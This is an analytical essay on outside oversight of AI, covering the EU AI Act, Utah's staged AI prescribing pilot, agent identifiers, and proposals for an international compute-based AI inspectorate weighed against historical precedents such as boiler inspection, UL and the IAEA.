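The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI mainly according to how it is used. For example, it treats AI that sorts job applicants or marks exams as high-risk and requires an assessment before sale. For most high-risk uses, the provider does this assessment itself. An outside assessor, called a notified body, is compulsory for some biometric systems, such as face recognition, when the provider hasn't fully applied common European standards. It is also compulsory for AI in products that already need outside assessment, including many medical devices. EU lawmakers have moved to postpone most of the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028.

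The Act deals with changing systems by requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so this exemption covers only changes that someone foresaw.

European law does not require an outside assessor to evaluate general-purpose models before release. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and report serious incidents, and the EU's AI Office can run its own evaluations. The MONITOR Act would therefore be stricter than European law on frontier models.

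The manufacturer normally chooses and pays the notified body, and the system has failed badly at least once. TÜV Rheinland, one of the German inspection organisations that began with boilers, was the notified body for the French company PIP, which secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the devices, unless they had evidence of a problem. An AI certifier that relies mainly on documents could miss similar deception.

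### Utah's prescribing pilot

Normally, only certain licensed professionals may prescribe medicine, so a state that lets an AI system do so is licensing a use. Utah began such a pilot on 5 October 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that an AI system from Nolla Health can write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

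The supervision loosens in stages, as it does for a teenager learning to drive:

| Patients | What the doctor does | When a mistake comes to light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–100 | Approves every prescription | Before the patient gets the drug |
| 101–500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | Possibly after treatment has started |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Only if it is in the sample, or the patient complains |

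The stages are good at finding common mistakes but poor at finding rare ones. If the system chose wrongly for one patient in 100, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one mistake among the first 100 patients, and more than a 99 per cent chance among the first 500. If it chose wrongly for one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61 per cent chance of no mistake among the first 500. By the earlier formula, 500 flawless prescriptions would show only that the error rate was probably below 0.6 per cent.

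That is probably good enough for acne cream. The treatments are mild compared with most prescription drugs, and a doctor who reviews the case can usually tell whether the choice was reasonable. Neither would be true of a system that prescribed chemotherapy, so Utah shouldn't assume that 500 is enough for other drugs. The doctor also has to pay attention, and someone who has approved 80 sensible prescriptions in a row may look less carefully at the next one.

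The weekly sample matters most in the long run, because it is the only stage that could catch a system that gets worse after an update. If the doctor checked 20 cases a week and the error rate rose to 1 per cent, the doctor would have about an 18 per cent chance of seeing a mistake in any week. It would be better to return the system to an earlier stage after a major update.

California also issues driverless-car permits in stages, and OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 was a rough version of the same idea. But early users of a frontier model have no list of approved actions to check it against, and the most serious misuse is unlikely to come from a small group of trusted partners.

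### Registering AI agents

Someone who deals with an AI agent online may not know whose it is. If the agent floods a small business with false orders, the owner needs to know whom to contact and who can turn it off. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information about it. A business could then check whether the system had a safety certificate, and an investigator could find out whom to question after an incident.

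*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) also proposes tying an agent to the person who sent it, by extending the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. A woman who wanted her agent to buy a chair could give it a credential showing that it acted for her and could spend up to £200. A shop could check the credential and refuse an order for 50 chairs.

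These proposals would work like number plates, which identify a car's owner but not necessarily its driver. An agent may have a developer, a company that built a product on the developer's model, and a user who gave the instructions, and any of them could be at fault. The register would be most useful if it named whoever can stop the agent quickly and left the courts to decide who is to blame.

Registration is easier to evade for AI agents than for cars. Police can see that a car has no plate, but anyone can run a freely available model on a private computer without giving it an identifier. An agent breaking into a company's systems is also very unlikely to present its credentials. Registration would work mainly by letting websites turn away unidentified agents. That won't stop determined criminals, but it would help with careless owners whose agents have gone wrong, and there may be many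 more careless owners than criminals.

Congress has considered a register that would be easier to keep because it would list only a few companies. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have created a public register of large frontier developers and required them to tell the Commerce Department who owned them. This wouldn't help the small business, though, because knowing that an agent runs on OpenAI's model still leaves more than a billion possible users.

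A register of agents could also become a record of what everyone does online. Number plates offer a way to limit this, since a passer-by sees only the number and the authorities hold the name. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most worthwhile where an agent can have a large effect, for example by moving money or contacting real people. A bank has good reason to require an identifier, while a website that gives train times could admit agents without one.

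## Proposals for an international AI inspectorate

One government's licensing rules don't bind developers in other countries. If the United States made its companies wait for approval, a Chinese company could keep training models, and the American companies would cite this as a reason not to wait. Some people who worry about such a race want an "IAEA for AI". They use the phrase for at least four kinds of body, only one of which would check compliance with limits.

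### Four bodies with one name

A scientific panel would weigh the evidence and publish reports, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. Afina and Lewis (2023) preferred this model in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. The UN now has such a panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its second brief on 22 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel told countries in the brief they could benefit from AI without building frontier models.

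A standards body would write technical rules for others to adopt. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, recommends existing models such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. A safety adviser would help governments on request, especially in an emergency. The IAEA does this for nuclear accidents, and *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) suggests that a similar body could maintain channels for countries to communicate in a crisis.

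An inspectorate would check compliance with agreed limits. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority that could inspect AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. The IAEA can't restrict how owners use their reactors, so the three were proposing a regulator as well as an inspectorate.

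António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was less specific. He told the Security Council in July 2023 that a new UN body for AI might draw on the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization or the IPCC, which do very different jobs. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, opposes global control of AI, according to a July report by RIA Novosti, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026).

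Brundage gives the clearest recent description of an inspectorate. The inspectorate would know where the largest data centres are, check that chips aren't disappearing and that nobody is smuggling out model weights, and audit the most powerful systems against minimum safety and security standards. Its staff would come from many countries, so that rival governments could accept its findings.

### What governments would declare

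Suppose the United States and China agreed that no developer would train a model with more than a set amount of computing power until it had passed certain safety tests. Each government would declare its large data centres, the advanced chips in them and any large training runs its developers planned.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. The equivalent of a plant's list of nuclear material is a hardware inventory, which would list a data centre's chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Companies would submit it in confidence. Krawec rates this as the least feasible of the three tools discussed in detail, because no international body has the power to demand the inventory.

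Inspectors would then compare the declarations with other evidence, such as chip makers' sales records and satellite images of large new buildings and the heat coming off them. A government that declared 100,000 chips after its companies had bought 150,000 would have to explain the difference.

### Chips compared with plutonium

In some ways chips are easier to count than plutonium. The operator of a reprocessing plant must estimate how much plutonium is stuck in the pipes, but a chip is a solid object that can carry a serial number. The supply chain is also narrow. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Brundage considers computing supply chains much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because there is one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. The comparison is odd, since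 TSMC and ASML are suppliers of AI hardware while the nuclear powers own finished bombs, but a register of new chips could still start at a handful of factories.

A count of chips shows what a country could train, but not whether it has done so. If a government puts plutonium into a bomb, that plutonium is missing from its stores, and a recount may reveal the loss. But a chip used for a month of forbidden training is still in its rack afterwards and looks the same as before. Nuclear work also leaves traces that inspectors can detect in minute amounts, as Afina and Lewis point out, while a training run leaves only records that its owner can delete.

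Small errors in the count would matter too. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a long training run. At that speed, 30,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations in about 96 days. If inspectors failed to account for 0.3 per cent of ten million such chips, the missing chips would be enough for that run. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports that smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips into China despite American export controls.

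### What inspectors would see

Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips were being used for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of all its computing, measured in hours of chip time. Each entry would record details such as the kind of work, the user and the model. The company would publish totals, and auditors would check them. In one illustration, research to make AI more capable falls from 66 per cent of a company's computing to 20 per cent, while 51 per cent goes to serving customers. The data centre would be just as busy either way, so an inspector who looked only at the building or its electricity bill would not detect the change.

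A company could cheat by labelling research as customer service. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total computing, one with 500,000 H100s could hide the work of 30,000, enough for 10^26 operations in 96 days. The IAEA has a similar problem at large reprocessing plants.

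Anthropic may soon provide some of this access voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well its staff can oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

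Foreign inspectors would be much harder to admit. Someone who can read a company's training records can learn how it trains its models, and American officials would expect a Chinese inspector to pass this on. Krawec mentions research on tamper-proof chips and cryptographic signatures, which might one day let inspectors confirm that a training run stayed within a limit without seeing the model. Another AI Frontiers essay, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argues that the two countries needn't wait for such technology and could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. That would probably work better than remote monitoring, if the companies and their governments would agree to it.

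### Breaches and responses

An undeclared data centre with 50,000 advanced chips or a training run above the limit would be an obvious breach. A few hours missing from a log might be an accident, as most gaps in nuclear accounts are. Brundage expects conduct to be harder to check than hardware. For example, a company might switch off an important safety feature because it was slowing down automated research, without anyone outside the company finding out.

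There may also be little time to react. The 2015 nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from having a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond if it started to build one. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI might take only hours, or even seconds, though others could take months. Quarterly inspections would be too infrequent to catch the faster changes in time. He hopes AI auditors could provide continuous monitoring, but doesn't claim to know which risks they could handle.

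Governments would then have to act on what the inspectors found. Wasil gives the example of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has stronger rights of access than the IAEA and can begin a "challenge inspection" at 12 hours' notice. Its members suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaking the chemical weapons treaty, but Russia, which has a veto in the UN Security Council, protected Syria from harsher measures there. The United States and China, the two countries an AI inspectorate would most need to inspect, also have vetoes.

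### Fewer than 10^26 operations

In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but California adopted the same figure that year in its law on frontier AI. The reasoning was that only very large runs could produce the most capable models, so officials could ignore smaller ones.

That reasoning now looks weak. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. An inspectorate that examined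 only runs above 10^26 operations would have missed most of that year's Claude models.

The table shows how long such a run would take on H100s at 40 per cent of full speed. The last column shows the time if better methods have cut the computing needed to a third.

| Chips | Days for 10^26 operations | Days with methods three times as efficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 29 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 96 | 32 |
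| 10,000 | 289 | 96 |
| 3,000 | 965 | 322 |

A site with 30,000 H100s would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A site with 3,000 would draw about 4 megawatts, like many ordinary data centres. With better training methods, the smaller site could take less than a year to train a model that would previously have taken it more than two and a half years.

In the forum discussion, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking computing power. One of these, Plan A, would make advances in training methods public. It assumes that inspectors would be monitoring every data centre large enough to exploit them. If smaller data centres can also use these advances, publishing them would help people whom inspectors are not monitoring.

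Vladimir Nesov replied that whether a computing threshold works depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities need. Kaplan said only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more than 10^26 operations. In Nesov's example, Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and later methods are three times as efficient, so a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. These figures are an outsider's guesses, but his main point is right. The disclosure discredits 10^26 as a permanent threshold without showing that a lower one would fail.

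A lower limit, like a spending threshold, would need regular cuts, and each cut would bring in more sites. Brundage thinks it may be quite feasible to track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but much harder to track the top 100, and harder still the top 1,000. A limit on computing could therefore probably gain some time, but less than its supporters thought before December.

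OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A more efficient training method wouldn't get around this limit, because the limit applies to the result of training. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its model much better at hacking. Inspectors would also have to run the model themselves or trust the developer's figures, because they couldn't estimate loss from satellite images.

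### The critics' case

Most of the critics wrote before these figures came out, and they raise more basic problems than the choice of threshold. One is that software can be copied. Other countries have a fair chance of noticing when someone ships a reactor or centrifuges across a border, but once a developer releases a model openly, anyone can download it and nobody can recall it. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards with a little more training, and that many models only one generation behind the best are free.

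They also stress that private firms lead the field. By their count, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Governments therefore don't control the chips, the talent or the know-how, and companies have a commercial reason to spread their products as widely as they can.

Klyman and Piliero's third objection is that no line divides safe AI from dangerous AI. A system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They say nuclear power does have such a line, because a country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue that a country either has a nuclear bomb or doesn't, whereas AI's military value grows gradually as the technology improves, so there is no single step for inspectors to guard. They acknowledge that superintelligence might be an exception.

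Horowitz and Kahn also deny that controls on chips can work the way controls on uranium do. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. China may eventually make equally good chips, and better algorithms may reduce the need for them. If cheap open models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controlling the few most advanced models won't achieve much.

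Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, raised a political difficulty. Governments act together against a danger once they agree that it is real and what it consists of, and Stewart thought nobody had yet established a credible way AI could destroy the world. Afina and Lewis agreed that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk. They worried that talk of such a risk was distracting from harm that AI was already doing, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

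Most of these critics do want some regulation. Afina and Lewis suggest approving AI products in stages, as with new medicines. Klyman and Piliero want governments to agree on rules of conduct. They think countries could give notice of large training runs, much as a US-Soviet agreement required each side to warn the other of dangerous manoeuvres at sea. But these notices would be declarations, and a suspicious government would soon want someone to check them.

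### Replies to the critics

The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, disputes the idea that nuclear technology came with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Governments negotiated the lines, and most proliferation crises were arguments about where they lay. This is a good answer to Klyman and Piliero's claim that extracting plutonium has no peaceful purpose, since Japan built the Rokkasho plant to extract it for reactor fuel. The 3.67 per cent cap on Iran's uranium enrichment was also negotiated between governments rather than determined by physics.

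The 2015 Iran nuclear deal capped uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent, a limit inspectors could check by measuring a sample. Diplomats could agree that no AI model may give serious help with biological weapons, but inspectors would have no comparable measurement to make. Computing power and loss are easier to measure, but neither closely tracks how dangerous a model is. An AI agreement would have to use a crude measure that would sometimes stop a harmless model and miss a harmful one.

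Röhrlich also thinks people exaggerate how ready governments were to control nuclear technology after Hiroshima. Several people involved thought they couldn't stop the bomb from spreading, and the first international authority took more than a decade to set up. Governments adopted the tools they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Stewart's condition may be too strict, because safeguards began with modest deals long before most governments accepted inspection of all their nuclear material.

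International inspection can work even when private companies own the facilities. Many nuclear power stations belong to private companies, and chemical weapons inspectors routinely visit private factories. In each case a government signs the agreement and requires its companies to admit inspectors. Klyman and Piliero themselves recommend the Outer Space Treaty as a model because it holds countries responsible for what their companies do.

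The objection that models can be copied is harder to answer. An inspectorate could do nothing about a model already on thousands of private computers, so it would have to act before release and prevent theft of the weights. It could still delay the spread of a dangerous ability. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls gain time, and Wasil thinks an agreement should aim to give researchers time to make advanced AI safe, rather than to hold it back for ever. Both sides therefore expect a delay at best, but they disagree about whether it would be long enough to be worthwhile. That depends on how fast training methods improve and how quickly safety researchers can use the time.

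Krawec asks which tools could work without an IAEA for AI, and takes no position on whether the world needs one. The most promising is a public database of news, company announcements, patents and chip shipments. The IAEA has an internal system of this kind, which collects new material twice a day and ranks it by relevance before analysts check it. Independent researchers could build one for AI without permission. Krawec also wants developers to report more incidents and test results voluntarily, and thinks the threat of legislation would encourage them. Either tool would give future inspectors something to compare with a company's declarations, though neither could catch a company determined to hide a training run.

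### Where governments stand in December 2026

Four initiatives from November 2026 deal with the international control of AI. None of them would yet send international inspectors anywhere.

| Initiative | Participants | Outside checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Testing "where appropriate" |
| Shenzhen talks, November | The United States and China | None announced |
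| Guterres's call, 23 November | Addressed to all UN members | "Independent, credible" oversight, not yet defined |
| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November | Britain, through the G20 | "Independent checks", not yet defined |

The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signatories of the Paris Call. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so an inspector would have nothing to measure compliance against.

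Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). In September the two governments had set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel is the most practical of these steps, though each government still decides what to report.

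At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The framework could grow into an inspectorate, but he didn't ask for one. He also won't be in office to push for it, since he leaves at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

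Participants at the Bridgetown summit also wanted shared regional pools of AI chips, so that every country could have a basic level of computing power, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. This resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology. An inspectorate could offer chips to countries that let it monitor their use. That might win over many governments, but it would not help persuade the United States or China, which already have plenty of chips.

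Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to promote the Manchester Compact during the country's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), says the compact would also cover human oversight and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The United States and China belong to the G20, which gives the compact an advantage over the Paris Call. But the United States may not want binding checks. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the agreement Trump reached with technology executives in September relied mainly on self-regulation.

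Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China together controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could exempt the strongest nuclear powers because its main purpose was to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but an AI inspectorate that exempted the United States and China would miss most frontier development. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles may therefore be a closer precedent than the IAEA. It let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile bases, and each side accepted this because it wanted to inspect the other.

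## Whether the precedents show that AI needs such institutions

People who cite Hartford, UL, the DMV and the IAEA in debates about AI usually mean more than that these bodies have useful designs. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Boilers, electricity, cars and nuclear energy created dangers that the people exposed to them couldn't judge.
2. Third-party bodies arose in response.
3. Those bodies made the technology safer or helped it to spread.
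4. AI is similar in the respects that made them work.

The argument's conclusion is that AI needs similar bodies. Transformer makes this argument about insurance, describing a "virtuous cycle" in which insurance encourages both safety and adoption. Even if all four premises are true, they show only that similar bodies would probably help with AI, which might still manage without them.

People couldn't judge the dangers in these cases for themselves, but the dangers were of different kinds. A mill worker couldn't see a crack in a boiler, a pedestrian can't tell whether an approaching driver is competent, and Israel can't tell what Iran intends to do with its uranium. AI raises all three problems, because a model can have a hidden fault, a careless user or a secretive developer. We therefore can't choose which institution to copy just from the fact that AI is hard to judge.

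Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* objects that governments regulated the effects of earlier technologies, not the technologies themselves. It cites the railways, where the law covered rates and worker safety but not tracks and switches. Focusing on effects may be sensible for AI, but the historical claim is inaccurate. The 1852 steamboat law specified the thickness of boiler plates. American federal rules now cover the installation, inspection and repair of railway signals, according to *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024).

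### Cases chosen for their institutions

Hartford, UL, the DMV and the IAEA were chosen as precedents because they exist. Even if only one dangerous technology in ten had ever produced such a body, a list compiled this way would include only the technologies that did. We therefore can't learn from it how often such bodies arise, or how technologies fare without them.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues noticed that researchers had mostly chosen their precedents for AI regulation by intuition, so they searched US federal agencies systematically. They scored agencies on five measures: binding words such as "shall" and "must" in their rules, the share of staff with doctorates, fines on large companies, how often the rules mention assessing risk, and how often they mention assessing uncertainty. The Environmental Protection Agency scored highest, with nearly twice the score of the Federal Reserve.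 The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the office that licenses commercial rocket launches also scored highly.

None of the four bodies could have appeared in this search, because Hartford and UL are private, DMVs are state agencies and the IAEA is international. The high scorer most like them is the Coast Guard, which took over the work of the steamboat inspectors, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*.

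The search gives policymakers more models to study, but it doesn't solve the selection problem. The researchers looked for agencies with extreme scores, so they couldn't find a technology that did well without an agency. Their scores also reflected the wording of rules more than the rules' results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scored zero for assessing uncertainty, although weighing uncertain evidence about drugs is a large part of its job. The researchers dropped a sixth measure, attention to tail risks, because they couldn't get valid results. That measure is probably the most relevant to frontier models. They say that listing an agency doesn't mean they endorse its approach.

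A better test would list dangerous technologies, including software, and then check which of them acquired outside oversight bodies.

### Ordinary software

Anyone can write and sell a program without a licence, and most programs reach users without an outside test. Even so, software spread through almost every business in a few decades. AI has so far spread in much the same way.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes how the US government paid for much of the early Internet research but left the design to engineers, who circulated proposals openly and agreed on standards by consensus. The government handed the main network to private companies in 1995. The engineers' standards body later refused an American request to change its protocols to make lawful surveillance easier.

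The government did try to control encryption, classing strong encryption products as munitions and restricting their export for about two decades. Determined foreign users got them anyway, while American companies lost sales. Some standards also included deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption, which contributed to flaws made public as late as 2023 in a radio system used by emergency services. The controls probably slowed the global spread of strong encryption, but they also left many ordinary users less secure.

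Software is a good counterexample to the claim that people won't adopt a complex technology until someone certifies it, but much weaker evidence that certification wouldn't help. Insecure software has done enormous damage, as the NotPetya cyberattack shows, and most buyers still can't judge the security of what they buy. Nobody knows how much of this damage a software equivalent of Underwriters Laboratories would have prevented.

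Governments check software whose failure could kill someone, such as software in aircraft and medical devices. The NTIA notes that the FDA already regulates some AI systems as medical devices. This suggests checking AI that prescribes drugs but not AI that corrects spelling, although a general-purpose model can do both. An AI agent can also do things that neither its developer nor its user asked for, which most ordinary programs can't.

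Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most technology regulation, warns that AI rules would amount to "occupational licensing requirements for coders" and argues that if code is speech, algorithms are too. The objection has some legal force, since free-speech cases helped to end the encryption controls. It would matter most for a law against publishing model weights, and less for the FRONTIER Act, which applies only to very large companies and doesn't require programmers to have a licence.

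### Other causes of safety

Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) argues from the history of car safety that the market doesn't protect people and regulation does. Ralph Nader's book on dangerous cars helped bring about the federal safety act of 1966. But the essay's example of seat belts only partly supports its argument, because a Volvo engineer, Nils Bohlin, developed the modern belt, and governments later made Volvo's competitors fit it.

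An American who worked beside a boiler in 1920 might have been kept safe by stronger steel, injury laws that made accidents expensive for employers, a state rule against lap joints, or Hartford's inspector. Safety records rarely separate the effects of such causes. The steamboat figures come closest, and they support a package of public rules rather than private inspection. The Norwegian car trial isolated the effect of inspection and found no effect on accidents.

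Defenders of these institutions can reply that the institutions helped improve the engineering. Hartford's inspectors had described the lap-joint crack years before Brockton, and UL's tests showed manufacturers what to redesign. This is a good reply, although nobody has measured how much the institutions contributed in this way. If the older bodies did much of their good by studying failures and publishing what they learned, an AI body that investigates incidents could be more useful than one that issues certificates.

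The evidence that outside bodies help a technology to spread is mixed. The online essay *Liability insurance for autonomous systems* argues that adoption stalls when nobody will insure a new technology, and that UL's listings helped insurers recognise safe electrical goods. In the 1920s, leaders of the American aviation industry asked for federal safety rules because they thought the public wouldn't trust aeroplanes otherwise, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. But cars were common long before most states examined drivers.

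### How long the institutions took

The last column of this table gives the first rules that plausibly made a large difference. The figures in brackets are years since commercial use began.

| Technology | Commercial start | First outside body | Effective rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US steamboats | 1807, the Clermont | 1838, federal inspectors (31) | 1852, pressure tests (45) |
| US mill boilers | Early 1800s | 1866, Hartford (about 60) | 1907, Massachusetts boiler rules (about 100) |
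| US electricity | 1882, Edison's New York power station | 1894, UL's predecessor (12) | 1897, National Electrical Code (15) |
| US cars | 1896, first Duryea cars | 1901, New York registration (5) | 1966, federal safety act (70) |
| Nuclear power | 1956, Calder Hall in Britain | 1957, IAEA (1) | 1970, Non-Proliferation Treaty (14) |
| AI chatbots | 2022, ChatGPT | 2023, UK AI Safety Institute (1) | Too early to say |

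Only the steamboat rules have a measured effect, so the other dates in that column are judgements. Someone who thought traffic codes had made the main difference to cars, for example, would choose the 1920s. According to Novak (2022), in *Willard Hurst, Technological Change, and the Transformation of American Public Law*, the legal historian Hurst explained such delays by arguing that American law focused too much on compensating the victims of car accidents and too little on preventing them. Many states began to write a reasonable traffic code only in the 1920s, and prevention got substantial attention only in the 1930s. Congress also took 32 years to strengthen the federal food and drug act it passed in 1906.

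Delays like these would be much too long for AI. If developers released a new generation of models every six months, even nuclear power's 14-year delay would span 28 generations. CSIS expects AI to move much faster than the cyber insurance market did. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes*, concludes that AI could advance dramatically for five years or more without meaningful political control.

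But the same post describes a much faster response. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged in the "flash crash". By 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission had published rules that made exchanges pause trading in certain shares if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The rules were narrow, and the commission still lacked good data on computerised trading, but it could act within five weeks because it already had staff, legal powers and a relationship with the exchanges. By contrast, the United States took about twenty years to pass a law against computer hacking after people began breaking into the telephone network in the 1960s.

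This is a good argument for setting up an AI body before anyone knows exactly which rules it should enforce. Vermeer describes the problem as the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change at first, but its risks become clear only once change is difficult. Parliament wrote the Red Flag laws too early to foresee light cars. The legal research group LawAI recommends "radical optionality", which means avoiding overregulation for now while quickly building the institutions, sources of information and legal powers that governments may need later. The legal scholar Bennett Moses similarly argues that lawmakers can't cope with changing technology just by drafting laws in technology-neutral language, and also need to consider the wider institutions.

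Officials would still have to use their powers in time. The flash crash was a visible warning that did limited damage, and an AI catastrophe might come without such a warning.

### What the nuclear comparison can tell us

The premise that AI resembles the older technologies is true of only some AI systems. Vermeer thinks nuclear governance is a useful model for AI that could do broad harm, needs large resources and depends on hardware that governments can monitor. The Internet is a better model for AI that poses little risk. For AI that is dangerous but easy to build, Vermeer looks to genetic engineering, where researchers agreed on many of the limits themselves. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that dangerous models may need less hardware than people thought, which would make frontier AI a little less like nuclear technology.

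*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that many uses of the analogy don't depend on a close resemblance between AI and nuclear technology, although critics often dismiss the comparison because software is so unlike uranium.

Researchers can borrow concepts from the precedents. Some have adapted the theory of nuclear deterrence to ask whether rival countries might hold back from building superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's project. Researchers can also learn which mistakes to avoid. Toby Ord, for example, found that Soviet spies had penetrated even the Manhattan Project, and concluded that an AI developer shouldn't postpone safety research in the hope that secrecy will preserve its lead. Nuclear history can also make ambitious plans easier to discuss, since governments once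 seriously considered the Baruch Plan.

These uses are valuable, but none of them shows that an AI institution would work. Iraq's secret programme is a good reason to ask how inspectors would find an undeclared data centre, but we can't infer from it how likely they would be to succeed. As Ord points out, history doesn't show what would have happened otherwise, so we can't compare the Cold War with one that had no IAEA. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe add that nuclear history is a single case and that its records may be biased.

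Hatz's review also has a selection problem, because it included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and researchers who write such works presumably think the comparison is worth making. The review is good evidence of how researchers use the comparison, but weaker evidence that using it leads to better policy.

### Three claims about need

"AI needs such institutions" can mean that they will appear, that they would help, or that nothing else would do.

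Such institutions have already begun to appear. In an article on AI insurance, LawAI attributes the boom in start-ups to a "trust gap" between young AI vendors and business customers who can't assess their products. AIUC and UL Solutions are selling certificates to close that gap. But these customers are paying to protect themselves, so certifiers have little commercial reason to examine harm to anyone else. The NTIA recommends making some accountability measures compulsory, depending on the risk.

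Whether such institutions would help depends on their design. The Gujarat experiment shows that changing the rules can make a nearly useless outside auditor quite accurate. An AI body would probably help most where it has a clear test to apply and is paid independently, as it could be for refund chatbots or acne prescriptions.

The claim that no other approach would work is the hardest to defend, because there are at least two serious alternatives, one of which is liability law. A developer that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to find precautions that no official has thought of, and under liability law harmless products don't have to wait for approval. Courts can also judge what happened instead of predicting what might.

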